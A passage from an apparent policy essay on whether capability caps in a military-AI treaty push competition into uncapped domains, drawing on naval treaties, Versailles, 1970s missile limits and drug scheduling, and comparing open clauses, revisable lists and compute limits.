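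Submarine tracking is less promising. The United States keeps more than half of its deployed strategic warheads on submarines, so it would have much to lose if China learned to find them. But China's missile submarines are fewer and noisier, and the US Navy has decades of experience hunting such submarines. Using the invented figures for a state that especially fears defeat, the United States would sign only if it estimated its chance of winning at below 77.5 percent, and its admirals might well estimate it higher.

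## Whether caps push competition into uncapped domains

A cap frees money and staff that a government would have spent on the capped domain. If the government moves them to an unlisted domain, the treaty may shift the danger instead of reducing it. This displacement is the fourth premise of the case against lists.

Displacement occurs when a treaty leads a state to invest more in uncapped domains than it otherwise would have. Secretly carrying on in the capped domain counts as cheating instead. If a state had already planned twenty submarines when it signed a treaty on battleships, and then built them, the treaty displaced nothing. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty, so historians have to infer it from earlier plans and budgets.

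### Why effort moves

The theory comes from the economics of employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who can measure only part of what their employees do. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. A factory that pays by the piece has a similar problem if workers produce more but do lower-quality work or wear out the machines.

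In the main version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, how burdensome an employee finds the work depends only on total effort, not on how it is divided among tasks. Raising the reward for one task therefore draws effort away from the others. They point out that an employer can also encourage a task without paying more for it, by making the competing tasks less rewarding. A capability cap can do this by accident. If a treaty makes further work on targeting software pointless, engineers' time is better spent on an unlisted domain, even though nobody has raised the reward for working on it.

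The assumption about cost treats effort as equally useful wherever it goes, but a sonar specialist may be of little use in a propaganda office. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers do best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that rewards for the first set don't distract from the second. Armed forces are already divided in a similar way, with separate budgets for the navy, the air force and the code-breakers. In *The Urge to Compete*, Gray (1974) even called the contest between "sister services" the real one for American defence agencies, with the Soviet Union serving to justify it. An admiral who loses a battleship to a cap would probably ask for another kind of ship before letting the army have the money. Displaced effort is therefore likely to go mostly to neighbouring domains.

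### When a partial cap backfires

In an invented example, a state spends 6 units of money on domain A, 4 on B and 2 on C. Each unit spent on A or B adds 1 to the danger that other states face, and each unit spent on C adds 3. The total danger is 6 + 4 + (2 × 3) = 16.

A treaty then caps A and B at 1 unit each, which frees 8 units, and leaves C off the list. If a share *d* of the freed money moves to C, spending there rises to 2 + 8d, and the total danger becomes

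1 + 1 + 3(2 + 8d) = 8 + 24d

This is more than 16 when d is above one third.

| Share of freed money that moves to C | Total danger |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| One quarter | 14 |
| One third | 16 |
| One half | 20 |
| All | 32 |

More generally, a partial cap backfires when

share displaced > danger per unit in the capped domains ÷ danger per unit in the uncapped domain

If the capped domains differ in danger, the top figure is their average, weighted by how much money each gives up.

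A cap normally cannot push more money into uncapped domains than it frees. So if the capped domains are the more dangerous ones, the cap reduces danger even when all the freed money moves. Displacement makes a treaty worse than no treaty only when the list omits a domain more dangerous than those it caps, which could easily happen if states refuse to list the weapons they value most. If an omitted domain were ten times as dangerous as the capped ones, the treaty would do more harm than good once just over 10 percent of the freed money moved there.

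The model assumes that every extra unit spent on C is as dangerous as the one before, although a fifth submarine tracker probably adds less than the first. It includes only one country, so it cannot show whether two rivals who both move into C cancel each other out or frighten each other into striking first. It leaves out the years it can take to build a new weapon, and any trust or information that the treaty brings. It also assumes that the total budget never grows. If generals demand new programmes in return for supporting a treaty, more money could go into C than the caps freed.

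### Battleships and cruisers after 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty is a good test because governments published their shipbuilding budgets. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. It also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had proposed totals for cruisers and destroyers too, but the negotiators could not agree on cruisers and dropped the idea after Britain asked for 450,000 tons of them and offered the United States only 300,000.

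Within two years, every signatory to the treaty was laying down cruisers of the maximum size. The political scientist Hedley Bull, whom Gray quotes, judged that the treaty "channelled competition into the field of cruisers, destroyers, and submarines". From 1927 to 1929, the rivalry between Britain and the United States caused serious friction. Some of these cruisers would have been built without the treaty. American designers had spent the two years before the conference working on 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, and Britain was already building cruisers only slightly smaller.

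Hansard's *New Construction British Empire and Japan* gives annual spending on new warships of all types. The British figures are actual spending, except the 1930 figure, which is an estimate. The Japanese figures are the sums voted for the financial year.

| Year | Britain (£ million) | Japan (million yen) |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 5.0 | 273.3 |
| 1922 | 3.7 | 225.3 |
| 1923 | 5.5 | 116.3 |
| 1924 | 7.3 | 88.0 |
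| 1927 | 11.2 | 90.0 |
| 1930 | 6.3 | 81.6 |

The Japanese figures limit how much shipbuilding money could have moved from capped to uncapped types. The share would have been highest if all 273 million yen spent in 1921 had gone to types the treaty would cap, and all 88 million spent in 1924 had gone to uncapped types. In that case, 88 million of the 273 million, or 32 percent, would have moved. By the rule above, the treaty would have backfired for Japan only if the uncapped ships were more than three times as dangerous per yen as battleships. That is hard to believe of cruisers but more plausible for submarines, since German submarines had devastated British merchant shipping in the First World War.

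The ceiling depends on how much Japan would have spent without the treaty. If economic trouble would have forced spending down to 150 million yen anyway, the treaty freed less money, and up to 59 percent of it could have moved. The figures also leave out any money that went to aircraft or the army.

*Japan's Navy*, a Reuters dispatch from July 1922, reported that Japan's first draft budget after the treaty cut 140 million yen from construction and maintenance, but that the net saving was only 74 million. Nearly all of the difference went on scrapping and reconstruction under the treaty. The Hawera Star's *Japanese Navy* (1925) reported a draft with 72 million yen for "auxiliary vessels" and 8 million for "warship construction". If "auxiliary vessels" meant cruisers, destroyers and submarines, as it usually did then, uncapped types were getting about nine tenths of a much smaller shipbuilding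 budget.

Displacement explains at most part of the tripling in Britain's spending on new ships between 1922 and 1927. Some of the increase paid for two battleships that the treaty allowed, and Britain had spent very little on new ships just after the war. A speaker in the House of Commons said in March 1922 that Britain had stopped building battleships at the Armistice, while "whole battle fleets" were under construction in America and Japan (Hansard 1922). Even at its height, the cruiser race was cheap by earlier standards. The British navy provided £10.0 million for new ships in 1927, compared with £18.7 million in 1914, according to Hansard's *New Construction*.

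The United States hardly shifted its spending. In *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, Walsh (1944) counted the naval vessels that each power laid down or funded between the conference and the start of 1929. Japan had 125, France 119, Italy 82, Britain 74 and the United States 11. Walsh was a senator campaigning for a bigger navy, and he counted a small submarine the same as a 10,000-ton cruiser. Britain laid down almost twice as much tonnage as Japan and the United States combined, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute. The American total is low by either measure.

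American admirals wanted to shift to other weapons. In 1925 the head of the navy asked for modernised battleships, longer-range submarines, more carrier aircraft and 10,000-ton cruisers. President Calvin Coolidge told the navy to set priorities and cut its request, and Congress authorised eight of the cruisers but funded only two. The treaty therefore led to a large shift in what Japan built but very little new building in the United States, where politicians wanted to keep the savings.

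Historians now generally agree that the naval treaties reduced spending and improved relations while they lasted, but did not end competition between navies, according to the U.S. Naval Institute history. The treaties' benefits probably outweighed the harm from the cruiser race. The race wrecked a 1927 conference in Geneva, but the quarrel was mainly between Britain and the United States, which were very unlikely to fight each other. Winston Churchill, then in charge of British finances, dismissed it as an argument over "silly little cruisers".

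### Carriers and the ships Japan built next

The 1922 naval treaty listed aircraft carriers but allowed Britain and the United States 135,000 tons each and Japan 81,000, far more than any of them had. In *The Washington Naval Treaty*, Somogyi and Blanton (2022), historians writing for the US Navy, argue that this encouraged carrier building, because navies had used most of their battleship allowance and hardly any of their carrier allowance. The treaty also let each navy convert two large hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan made *Akagi* and *Kaga* in the same way.

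Both Japanese ships took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and carriers replaced battleships as the main weapon of the Pacific war. Britain, Japan and the United States were all building or operating carriers before the treaty took effect, but the treaty made large carriers cheaper and gave admirals a reason to learn how to use them. Whether this was worse than no treaty depends on whose security is being considered. Carriers let Japan strike Hawaii, but the United States also needed them to cross the Pacific, where the treaty had stopped it from fortifying new bases. Without the treaty, both navies would have had more battleships and probably fewer or later carriers.

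The carrier limits suggest that an AI cap set well above current performance can give every military a target to build towards and a legal argument for funding the work.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the list by setting totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan responded by building up to each new limit and investing in what the treaty left uncapped. Its 1934 programme planned 48 ships, and 26 were of types that the treaty did not cap by number or total tonnage: 16 torpedo boats and ten other vessels, made up of tenders, tankers, submarine chasers and repair ships. The programme gave 432 million yen to ships and only 33 million, or 7 percent of the total, to eight new naval air groups. But in December 1941 the Japanese navy's land-based bombers sank two of Britain's most powerful warships off Malaya.

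Some of the displaced effort produced poor weapons. The treaty exempted ships of up to 600 tons, so Japanese designers crowded heavy armament onto small torpedo boats. One capsized in 1934, and the navy had to spend heavily to make other ships more stable. Japan also designed the small carrier *Ryūjō* to stay below 10,000 tons, the size at which the Washington treaty began to count a ship as a carrier. It was too small to work well, and the London treaty closed the loophole before the ship was finished.

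Other ships were closer to cheating. Japan declared its *Mogami* class as light cruisers of 10,000 tons, but they displaced more than 12,000, which broke the treaty. Their designers had also planned from the start to replace their guns with the larger ones of a heavy cruiser. Two of the tankers in the 1934 programme later became aircraft carriers.

The London treaty explains only part of Japan's naval expansion. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and its annual spending on naval construction more than doubled between 1933 and 1935. A government with those ambitions would have wanted more ships and aircraft under any rules. The treaty probably affected the mix of weapons more than the total, but once that mix included long-range bombers and half-disguised carriers, it was worse for Japan's rivals than the cruisers of the 1920s had been.

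### German rockets after Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles is a popular example of displacement because it restricted Germany's artillery and banned its tanks and military aircraft but had no rule on rockets. EBSCO's *German V-1 and V-2 Weapons Are Deployed* gives the usual account. The German military noticed the gap early. In 1932 Captain Walter Dornberger visited an amateur rocket group in Berlin and hired one of its members, Wernher von Braun, who later led development of the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile.

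Michael Neufeld, a historian of the programme, told the BBC (2008) that this explanation "doesn't quite add up", because Germany was secretly violating the treaty as much as it could. An army that was testing forbidden tanks in the Soviet Union had little need for a legal weapon. The army's early plans also support Neufeld, since Colonel Becker, who ran its ballistics section, originally wanted long-range rockets to deliver poison gas, which Versailles also prohibited. The lack of a ban on rockets may have made it easier to work on them openly in Germany, but it can't have been the main reason the army wanted them.

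The timing also suggests that the treaty's military limits did not push German effort from artillery into rockets. If they had, some of that effort should have gone back to artillery after Hitler openly rejected the limits in 1935. But the great expansion of the rocket programme came afterwards, when Germany was also building all the guns and aircraft it could.

The rockets may not have left Germany's enemies worse off, either. The V-2 killed several thousand people from September 1944 onwards, but it was inaccurate and came too late to affect the outcome of the war, and each one was an extremely expensive way to deliver a ton of explosive. Germany might have been more dangerous if it had put the same resources into fighter aircraft. The V-2 mattered more in the long run, because American and Soviet engineers learned from it and built missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. A drafter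 in 1919 would have had to look forty years ahead to see why rockets belonged on the list.

### Multiple warheads after 1972

The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles froze land-based launchers for five years at 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet, with separate ceilings for submarines. It barred new silos but did not limit warheads, so the obvious way to add firepower was to put more warheads on each missile. By the late 1970s the United States had three warheads on each of 550 land-based Minuteman III missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine-launched Poseidon missiles, for a total of roughly 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers.

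Additional warheads may well have been more dangerous than additional launchers. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles to destroy all the other side's silos, twice as many as it has. With ten per missile, it would need only 200 and could keep 800 in reserve, so each side would have a reason to fire first in a crisis.

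But this shift began before the agreement was signed. Minuteman III entered service in 1970 and Poseidon in 1971. The United States also had another motive. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the Soviet Union was approaching numerical parity in nuclear weapons by the early 1970s, so American leaders looked for an advantage in quality instead. One of the original reasons for multiple warheads was to overwhelm missile defences. The ABM Treaty, signed on the same day as the agreement, largely removed that reason, but deployment continued.

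There is better evidence that the agreement encouraged new programmes that it did not restrict. American military chiefs made their support conditional on a set of "assurances". One, quoted by Gray, was that the government should "maximize strategic capabilities within the constraints" of the agreements. Another was that it should pursue vigorous research to keep America's technological lead. Within weeks of the signing, the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked Congress to fund a long-range cruise missile for submarines, a type that the agreement did not cover. Gray thought in 1974 that the early evidence showed the agreement encouraging the technological race, though he acknowledged that the data were still missing.

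Having no treaty would probably have been worse. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union was adding more than 200 land-based missiles a year. Without an agreement, both sides would still have developed multiple warheads, and the Soviet Union might have put them on more missiles. The main failure in 1972 was leaving multiple warheads uncapped, which allowed at least one of the two governments to deploy them as it had already planned.

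### New drugs for old

Drug control provides many more cases, because governments add substances to their lists every year. The main international drug treaties name the controlled substances one by one in schedules. A chemist who slightly alters a listed molecule may produce an unlisted drug with much the same effect. Officials call these drugs new psychoactive substances.

European Union members reported 24 previously unreported substances to the EU's drugs agency in 2009, 101 in 2014 and 98 in 2015. Individual bans show more directly that sellers switch to substances that are still legal. In April 2010, Britain banned mephedrone, a stimulant that shops and websites had sold legally. Sellers promptly offered a related stimulant, naphyrone, as its replacement, and Britain banned that in July. The first ban very likely caused the switch, given the timing and the fact that naphyrone's main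 attraction was that it was still legal.

The replacement can be more dangerous than the original. In 2019 China, the source of many of these substances, began controlling all drugs related to the opioid fentanyl as a group. New fentanyls almost stopped appearing in the European reports. At about the same time, the reports began to include nitazenes, a chemically different family of opioids, some of which are stronger than fentanyl.

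However, the yearly counts don't measure harm, because a substance that police found once counts as much as one with 100,000 users. The counts also fell to 51 in 2017 and 26 in 2023 while the lists of banned drugs kept growing, so banning a drug doesn't always lead to a new one. Pressure on the shops and factories probably also contributed to the fall. Some mephedrone users went back to cocaine or ecstasy, which had been illegal for decades, instead of switching to the next legal powder.

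Drug sellers are an extreme case because their customers want an effect and care little which molecule provides it. Armies are often choosier, but in both fields restrictions have tended to push effort to the nearest substitute, such as from battleships to cruisers or from mephedrone to naphyrone. Treaty drafters can use this pattern to predict what engineers will work on after a particular cap, since it will probably resemble their earlier work. This is easier than the very hard task of predicting which domain will decide a war in twenty years.

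### How quickly AI effort could move

AI developers can switch domains faster than shipyards can. Britain took nearly five years to build the battleship *Nelson*, and a yard equipped for such ships could not quickly switch to building aircraft. A cluster of computer chips can train a sonar program one week and a tool for analysing an enemy's trade the next. Software engineers can change projects within days, although learning a military speciality takes longer. Developers can also repurpose trained models, as researchers did when they retrained a small general model for persuasion.

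Treaty-making has not sped up in the same way. The London treaty capped the number of cruisers eight years after the Washington treaty, when the race had already peaked. Unless an AI treaty has a clause on future weapons, its members would have to negotiate each addition to the list while they were already putting chips and engineers into the next domain. Even a two-year amendment process, which would be quick for arms control talks in Geneva, could leave the treaty several generations of software behind.

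However, flexible resources can also leave the military. Companies that run chatbots or design medicines will rent spare chips, whereas a yard that lost its battleship orders had few customers except navies. Much would depend on who controlled the freed resources. A defence ministry that owned its computers and kept its budget would probably find another military use for them, as the Japanese navy did with part of its money. A ministry that rented computing from a commercial provider might rent less, especially if its treasury wanted the savings as much as Coolidge did.

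It also isn't clear that money and chips limit progress in the uncapped domains. Training a narrow tool can be cheap, and a rich state that wants a better submarine tracker can already afford the computing. It may lack sonar recordings, sensors at sea or crews who trust the software, and a cap on targeting would free none of these. In the model's terms, the freed money could move to C and add very little danger. Skilled people are a more serious concern, because a country may have only a few hundred engineers who understand both machine learning and weapons, and a cap would free some of them to work in uncapped domains.

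The risk is greatest in neighbouring domains that use the same software as the capped one. If a treaty capped strike planning, the obvious place to move its engineers would be convoy scheduling, where they could legally spend years improving the same software. The convoy scheduler could then be used to plan strikes without any conversion, whereas Japan needed months in a dockyard to turn a tanker into an aircraft carrier.

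## Alternatives to a fixed list

The first premise of the case against lists is that an enforceable cap must name the domains it covers. Legislators often avoid naming things in advance, and the drafters of some arms treaties have done the same.

### Rules, standards and the gas declaration of 1899

In legal terms, a closed list of AI domains is a rule, and an open clause about purposes or effects is a standard. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas a judge settles the content of a standard afterwards. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, illustrates the difference with a government that wants to keep a river clean. It could list the substances that nobody may release into the water, or it could forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and let a court decide later which ones count.

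Rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret and apply, as Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Rules therefore suit conduct that occurs often, such as driving, where one speed limit applies to millions of people. Suppose negotiators need 50 days to agree on a list entry, and leaving the question open would add five days of argument to every dispute. The entry saves time only if it settles more than ten disputes. A military AI tool may be obsolete after two or three, which favours a standard over a list entry.

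This reasoning assumes that a court will eventually decide what a standard means. In arms control the judges are usually governments, often including the accused one, so the meaning might never be settled. But drafters can combine rules and standards. Kaplow points out that a standard becomes more like a rule if it comes with a partial list, a set of criteria, or a technical study that everyone expects the judge to follow.

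The history of gas warfare shows how narrow wording can leave gaps in a ban. In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). This wording did not cover a shell that also scattered shrapnel, and Germany fired such shells, containing an irritant, in October 1914. Nor did it cover gas released from containers on the ground, which required no projectile. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of chlorine cylinders and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines.

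Less than four weeks later, a member of the House of Commons asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, a war minister, conceded that the declaration's terms covered only projectiles, but added that its object was obviously to stop the spread of gas, however it was released, according to Hansard (1915).

The gap in the declaration's wording did not cause the gas war. A separate Hague rule already prohibited poison, and Roos recounts in *How the Shocking Use of Gas in World War I* (2021) that both sides had tried to use noxious gases from the start of the war. Both sides later fired shells whose only purpose was to spread gas, which the declaration plainly forbade. The narrow wording mainly gave Germany a legal argument in the first weeks, when other governments most needed to make a clear accusation.

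Experts reporting to the Washington conference of 1922 considered listing the forbidden gases but gave up, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history by the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders. They thought nobody could restrict the manufacture of particular gases, because several had large peacetime uses, and nobody could supervise research that might discover new ones. They concluded that limits could not be based on the kind of gas, and proposed only to protect cities and other large groups of civilians. The American delegation overruled its own experts and persuaded the conference to condemn the use in war of all poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The resulting treaty never came into force, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 adopted the same approach.

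### Defining a weapon by its purpose

Banning the use of gas in war was easier than banning its possession, because factories need many of the same chemicals. Experts at the League of Nations spent several years on this problem. Their solution, now called the general purpose criterion, first appeared in full in the draft treaty for the World Disarmament Conference and is still the basis of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997.

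The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, says the treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

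The test of types and quantities lets inspectors infer intent from what they can see. A waterworks with 50 tons of chlorine is unremarkable if it treats enough water to need that much. The same chlorine in artillery shells has no permitted purpose, and neither does a ton of sarin, a nerve agent with no industrial use.

This clause has worked well as a definition. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018 was on none of the convention's lists, but the convention already prohibited it. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped cylinders of chlorine, which is also unlisted, on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Syria could not reply that chlorine was unlisted, so it denied the attack. The clause evidently did not deter Syria, but by the time of the 2023 finding, member states had suspended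 its vote in the organisation over earlier attacks.

The exceptions in the Chemical Weapons Convention have caused more trouble. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen held more than 800 people, and well over 100 hostages died. Russia treated this as law enforcement, for which the convention allows the use of toxic chemicals without listing which ones. Only in December 2021 did members decide, by a vote rather than by consensus, that spraying such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement.

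An imaginary launcher tracker can show how such a clause might work for AI. It uses satellite pictures, road maps and fuel delivery records to predict where a rival's mobile missile launchers will be in an hour. Its developers adapted it from a program that predicts when delivery vans will arrive. A treaty that listed submarine tracking, missile interception and attacks on command networks would not cover the tracker, although the tracker could threaten a country's ability to retaliate.

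An open clause might forbid "AI tools intended to let a party destroy another party's nuclear forces before launch". This would cover the tracker from its first day, whatever its owner called it. Proving intention would be much harder than it is with chemicals. The quantity of software is no evidence, because an owner can make a thousand copies in a minute, and its type is weak evidence when the code came from a parcel company. The best evidence would probably be the tracker's training data and its connections to other systems, since no parcel company needs thousands of labelled pictures of missile launchers. But the owner could say that it uses the tracker to learn how to hide its own launchers. That would be a protective purpose, and without an exception for such purposes the treaty would stop countries from testing their own defences.

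### Lists that can grow

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has lists, called schedules. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) states that the schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Factories that make listed chemicals above certain amounts must declare them and accept inspections. The ban also covers weapons made from unlisted chemicals, but most routine checking relies on the schedules because inspectors cannot visit every chemical plant in the world.

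A treaty can prohibit a domain without naming it, which weakens the first premise but does not refute it. If the treaty is enforced through regular inspection, someone still has to write a list.

Many entries cover whole families of chemicals. The entry that includes sarin also covers its relatives with different carbon chains of up to ten atoms, whether or not anyone has made them. A list of AI domains could similarly name "tools that predict the position of vehicles belonging to nuclear forces, from any kind of data", which would include the launcher tracker and many variations on it. Negotiators would then have to foresee fewer things, though they would still have to think of each family.

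The convention's members changed the schedules for the first time after the Salisbury attack. The poison belonged to the Novichok group of nerve agents.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attackers use the nerve agent in Salisbury |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals |
| 14 January 2019 | The OPCW's Executive Council recommends the change |
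| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects |
| 27 November 2019 | The member states adopt the change |
| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect |

The process took 600 days from proposal to effect, or 826 from the attack. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) gives most of these dates. If nobody had objected within 90 days of the council's recommendation, the change would have counted as approved. Russia's objection sent it to a conference of all the members, who can decide by a two-thirds majority if they don't reach consensus, so Russia could delay the change but not veto it alone.

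CBW Events (2019) reported from the conference that Burundi objected on the same day to Russia's own proposal for additions. Russia then revised its proposal, and the United States and Britain responded favourably. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia dropped its opposition to the Western proposal after the others accepted its additions. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) records that members adopted both proposals by consensus. Adding an entry can therefore involve the same bargaining as writing the original list.

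The delay before the proposal was much longer. Soviet chemists developed Novichok agents during the Cold War, before the convention came into force, and one of the chemists published chemical structures in a book in 2008. Some governments preferred not to discuss the agents, partly for fear of spreading knowledge of how to make them. Although specialists knew about the agents, the schedules omitted them for over twenty years, until a public poisoning prompted states to add them.

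The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a list that officials can extend without passing a new law. An annex names eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and describes high-risk uses of AI within each. The European Commission may add a use if it falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. The European Parliament or the member governments can block the addition within three months, or six if they extend the period. But the Commission cannot add a ninth area this way, so an unforeseen field would need new legislation. The act is a useful model of procedure, but it offers little evidence of what rival armies would accept, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

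Somebody would have to propose adding the launcher tracker before a revisable list could cover it. The state that owned one would keep quiet, and its rival might never find out, since the tool would not leave victims for doctors to examine, as Novichok did. If the rival's spies did discover it, the rival would have to decide whether to reveal what they knew. Even if the tracker were then added as quickly as Novichok was, the owner could use it lawfully for 20 months after the proposal.

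### Clauses about weapons nobody has built

Drafters can also try to regulate weapons that do not yet exist. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences built from interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, but its negotiators knew that lasers might one day do the same job. In Agreed Statement D, attached to the treaty in 1972, the two governments agreed that if either side created defences "based on other physical principles", with components that could substitute for the existing ones, specific limits on them would be subject to discussion and agreement. The stated aim was to uphold the general ban on deploying defences that the treaty did not expressly permit.

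The dispute began after President Ronald Reagan announced a programme in 1983 to develop missile defences, including lasers in space. Another article of the treaty banned developing and testing space-based systems. In October 1985 American officials announced a new "broad" interpretation, under which that article covered only the technologies of 1972. Agreed Statement D would then let the United States develop and test lasers in space, and would require Soviet agreement only to deploy them. The Soviet Union rejected this interpretation, as did Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators.

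The treaty defined a missile defence system by its function, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Supporters of the narrow reading thought the word "currently" left room for later inventions, so the testing ban applied to lasers too. Supporters of the broad reading relied mainly on a special statement about new technologies, which was intended to prevent a gap in the treaty. They argued that the statement would have been unnecessary if the treaty already covered those technologies.

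The clause still restrained the United States to some extent. The Reagan administration insisted that the broad reading was correct but said it would keep to the narrow one for the time being. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and concluded in 1987 that the Senate had approved the narrow reading, and Congress refused to fund tests that would violate it. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. Both readings prohibited deployment without Soviet consent. Compliance was also easier because the technology was far from ready.

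New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, had a weaker provision for new weapons. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and set up a joint commission that was supposed to meet twice a year, according to CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START*. If one party believed that a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging, it could raise the question in the commission, but the text did not require the other party to accept a limit or hold back the weapon while they talked.

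In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian weapons. One was Avangard, a hypersonic glider, which Russia showed to American inspectors the following year. Avangard flew on a long-range missile that New START already counted, so the treaty's clause on new kinds of weapons was not needed. The clause was more relevant to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which fitted no existing category. American officials thought the treaty should cover such weapons, but Russia disagreed. Russia suspended inspections in 2022 and its participation in the treaty in 2023, and Putin announced successful tests of Poseidon and Burevestnik in October 2025. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without having limited either weapon.

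The ABM Treaty's clause barred deployment of a new weapon until the parties agreed on it, whereas New START's let its owner deploy it while they disagreed. An AI treaty with the ABM rule would give the owner of an AI system that tracks missile launchers a reason to negotiate, while the New START rule would give that owner a reason to stall.

Either clause would first have to apply to the tracker. Under wording like Agreed Statement D, the tracker would have to substitute for something the treaty already capped. Its owner could say that it replaces nothing, since it only forecasts traffic and an officer still chooses the targets. Under wording about a "new kind" of tool, the owner could say that the tracker is an improved version of an old program, since engineers can describe almost any program that way. The rival would also need to know that the tracker existed before it could raise the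 question, and nobody outside the building would notice a test of the tracker, whereas satellites can observe a missile test.

### Prohibiting whatever is not permitted

A treaty can avoid naming forbidden domains by naming permitted ones, or by requiring permission for anything above a certain size. The draft agreement on superintelligence takes the second approach, measuring size by computation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presents an earlier version of the idea and takes some of its principles from the nuclear and chemical treaties.

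The draft by Scher and colleagues also reverses the burden of proof by presuming that a developer who breaks the computation limits without authorisation aimed to create superintelligence. Developers may use only techniques on an approved list above 10^22 operations. The draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, to stop developers from improving an old model indefinitely. The EU AI Act similarly presumes that a general model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risks, but it lets the developer argue otherwise.

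No treaty limiting computation is in force, so evidence on reversed defaults has to come from other fields. Britain adopted one for drugs in 2016, after years of banning substances one at a time while sellers moved to the next. The Psychoactive Substances Act prohibits supplying any substance that affects the mind, except listed ones such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. Hundreds of shops stopped selling such drugs, although street dealers took over part of the trade. In 2017 two prosecutions for selling laughing gas collapsed because it might have counted as a medicine, but an appeal court later ruled that the act covered it. The dispute had shifted to the list of exceptions, but a court was available to settle it within months.

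A limit on computation would miss many small specialised tools. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training data

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Llama 3.1-8B, the small model in the persuasion experiments, has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion fragments of text, which gives roughly 7 × 10^23 operations. A launcher tracker might need only 500 million parameters and 500 billion pieces of data, because it does not have to learn law, cookery or French. That comes to 1.5 × 10^21 operations, about a seventh of the level at which monitoring begins. A real example is AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its creators a share of a Nobel Prize. By a common estimate, its training took about 3 × 10^21 operations.

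Scarce data would often hold back such tools more than a limit on computation would. Developers could also adapt an existing model with a little extra training, well under the limit for old models.

Negotiators could lower the limit to 10^21 operations. But a single H100 chip at half its rated speed can perform that many in 23 days, so inspectors would have to watch individual chips instead of large clusters. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers and think it would be wrong to try. Even this limit would gradually lose its effect as algorithms improved.

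A treaty could instead ban all military AI except for a list of permitted uses. This would cover the tracker at any size, but it would also require armed forces to ask permission for spam filters and translation programs. The difficulty of defining what the treaty covers would then lie entirely in defining "military".

### Comparing the designs

The ratings below are judgments based on these precedents.

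| Design | Coverage of unlisted tools | Clarity | Verifiability | Speed of change | Exposure to a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open clause | Wide | Low in borderline cases | Poor without access to data and connections | Needs no change to cover a new tool | High if judging a breach requires consensus |
| Revisable list | None until members add the tool | High | Fair for listed tools | 20 months for Novichok agents | Low with majority voting, high with consensus |
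| Clause on future weapons | Successors to capped tools | Low | Poor, since the owner knows first | As fast as rivals can agree | High, but harmless if deadlock blocks deployment |
| Limit on computation | Wide above the limit, none below it | High | Good for large training runs | Immediate in an emergency, under the superintelligence draft | High for any lasting change |

An open clause covers the largest number of narrow tools, and a computation limit is the easiest to check. But the tools that a computation limit misses are largely the ones a cap on narrow military AI is meant to cover, so the limit is useful alongside a list but a poor substitute for one.

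### How long amendments take

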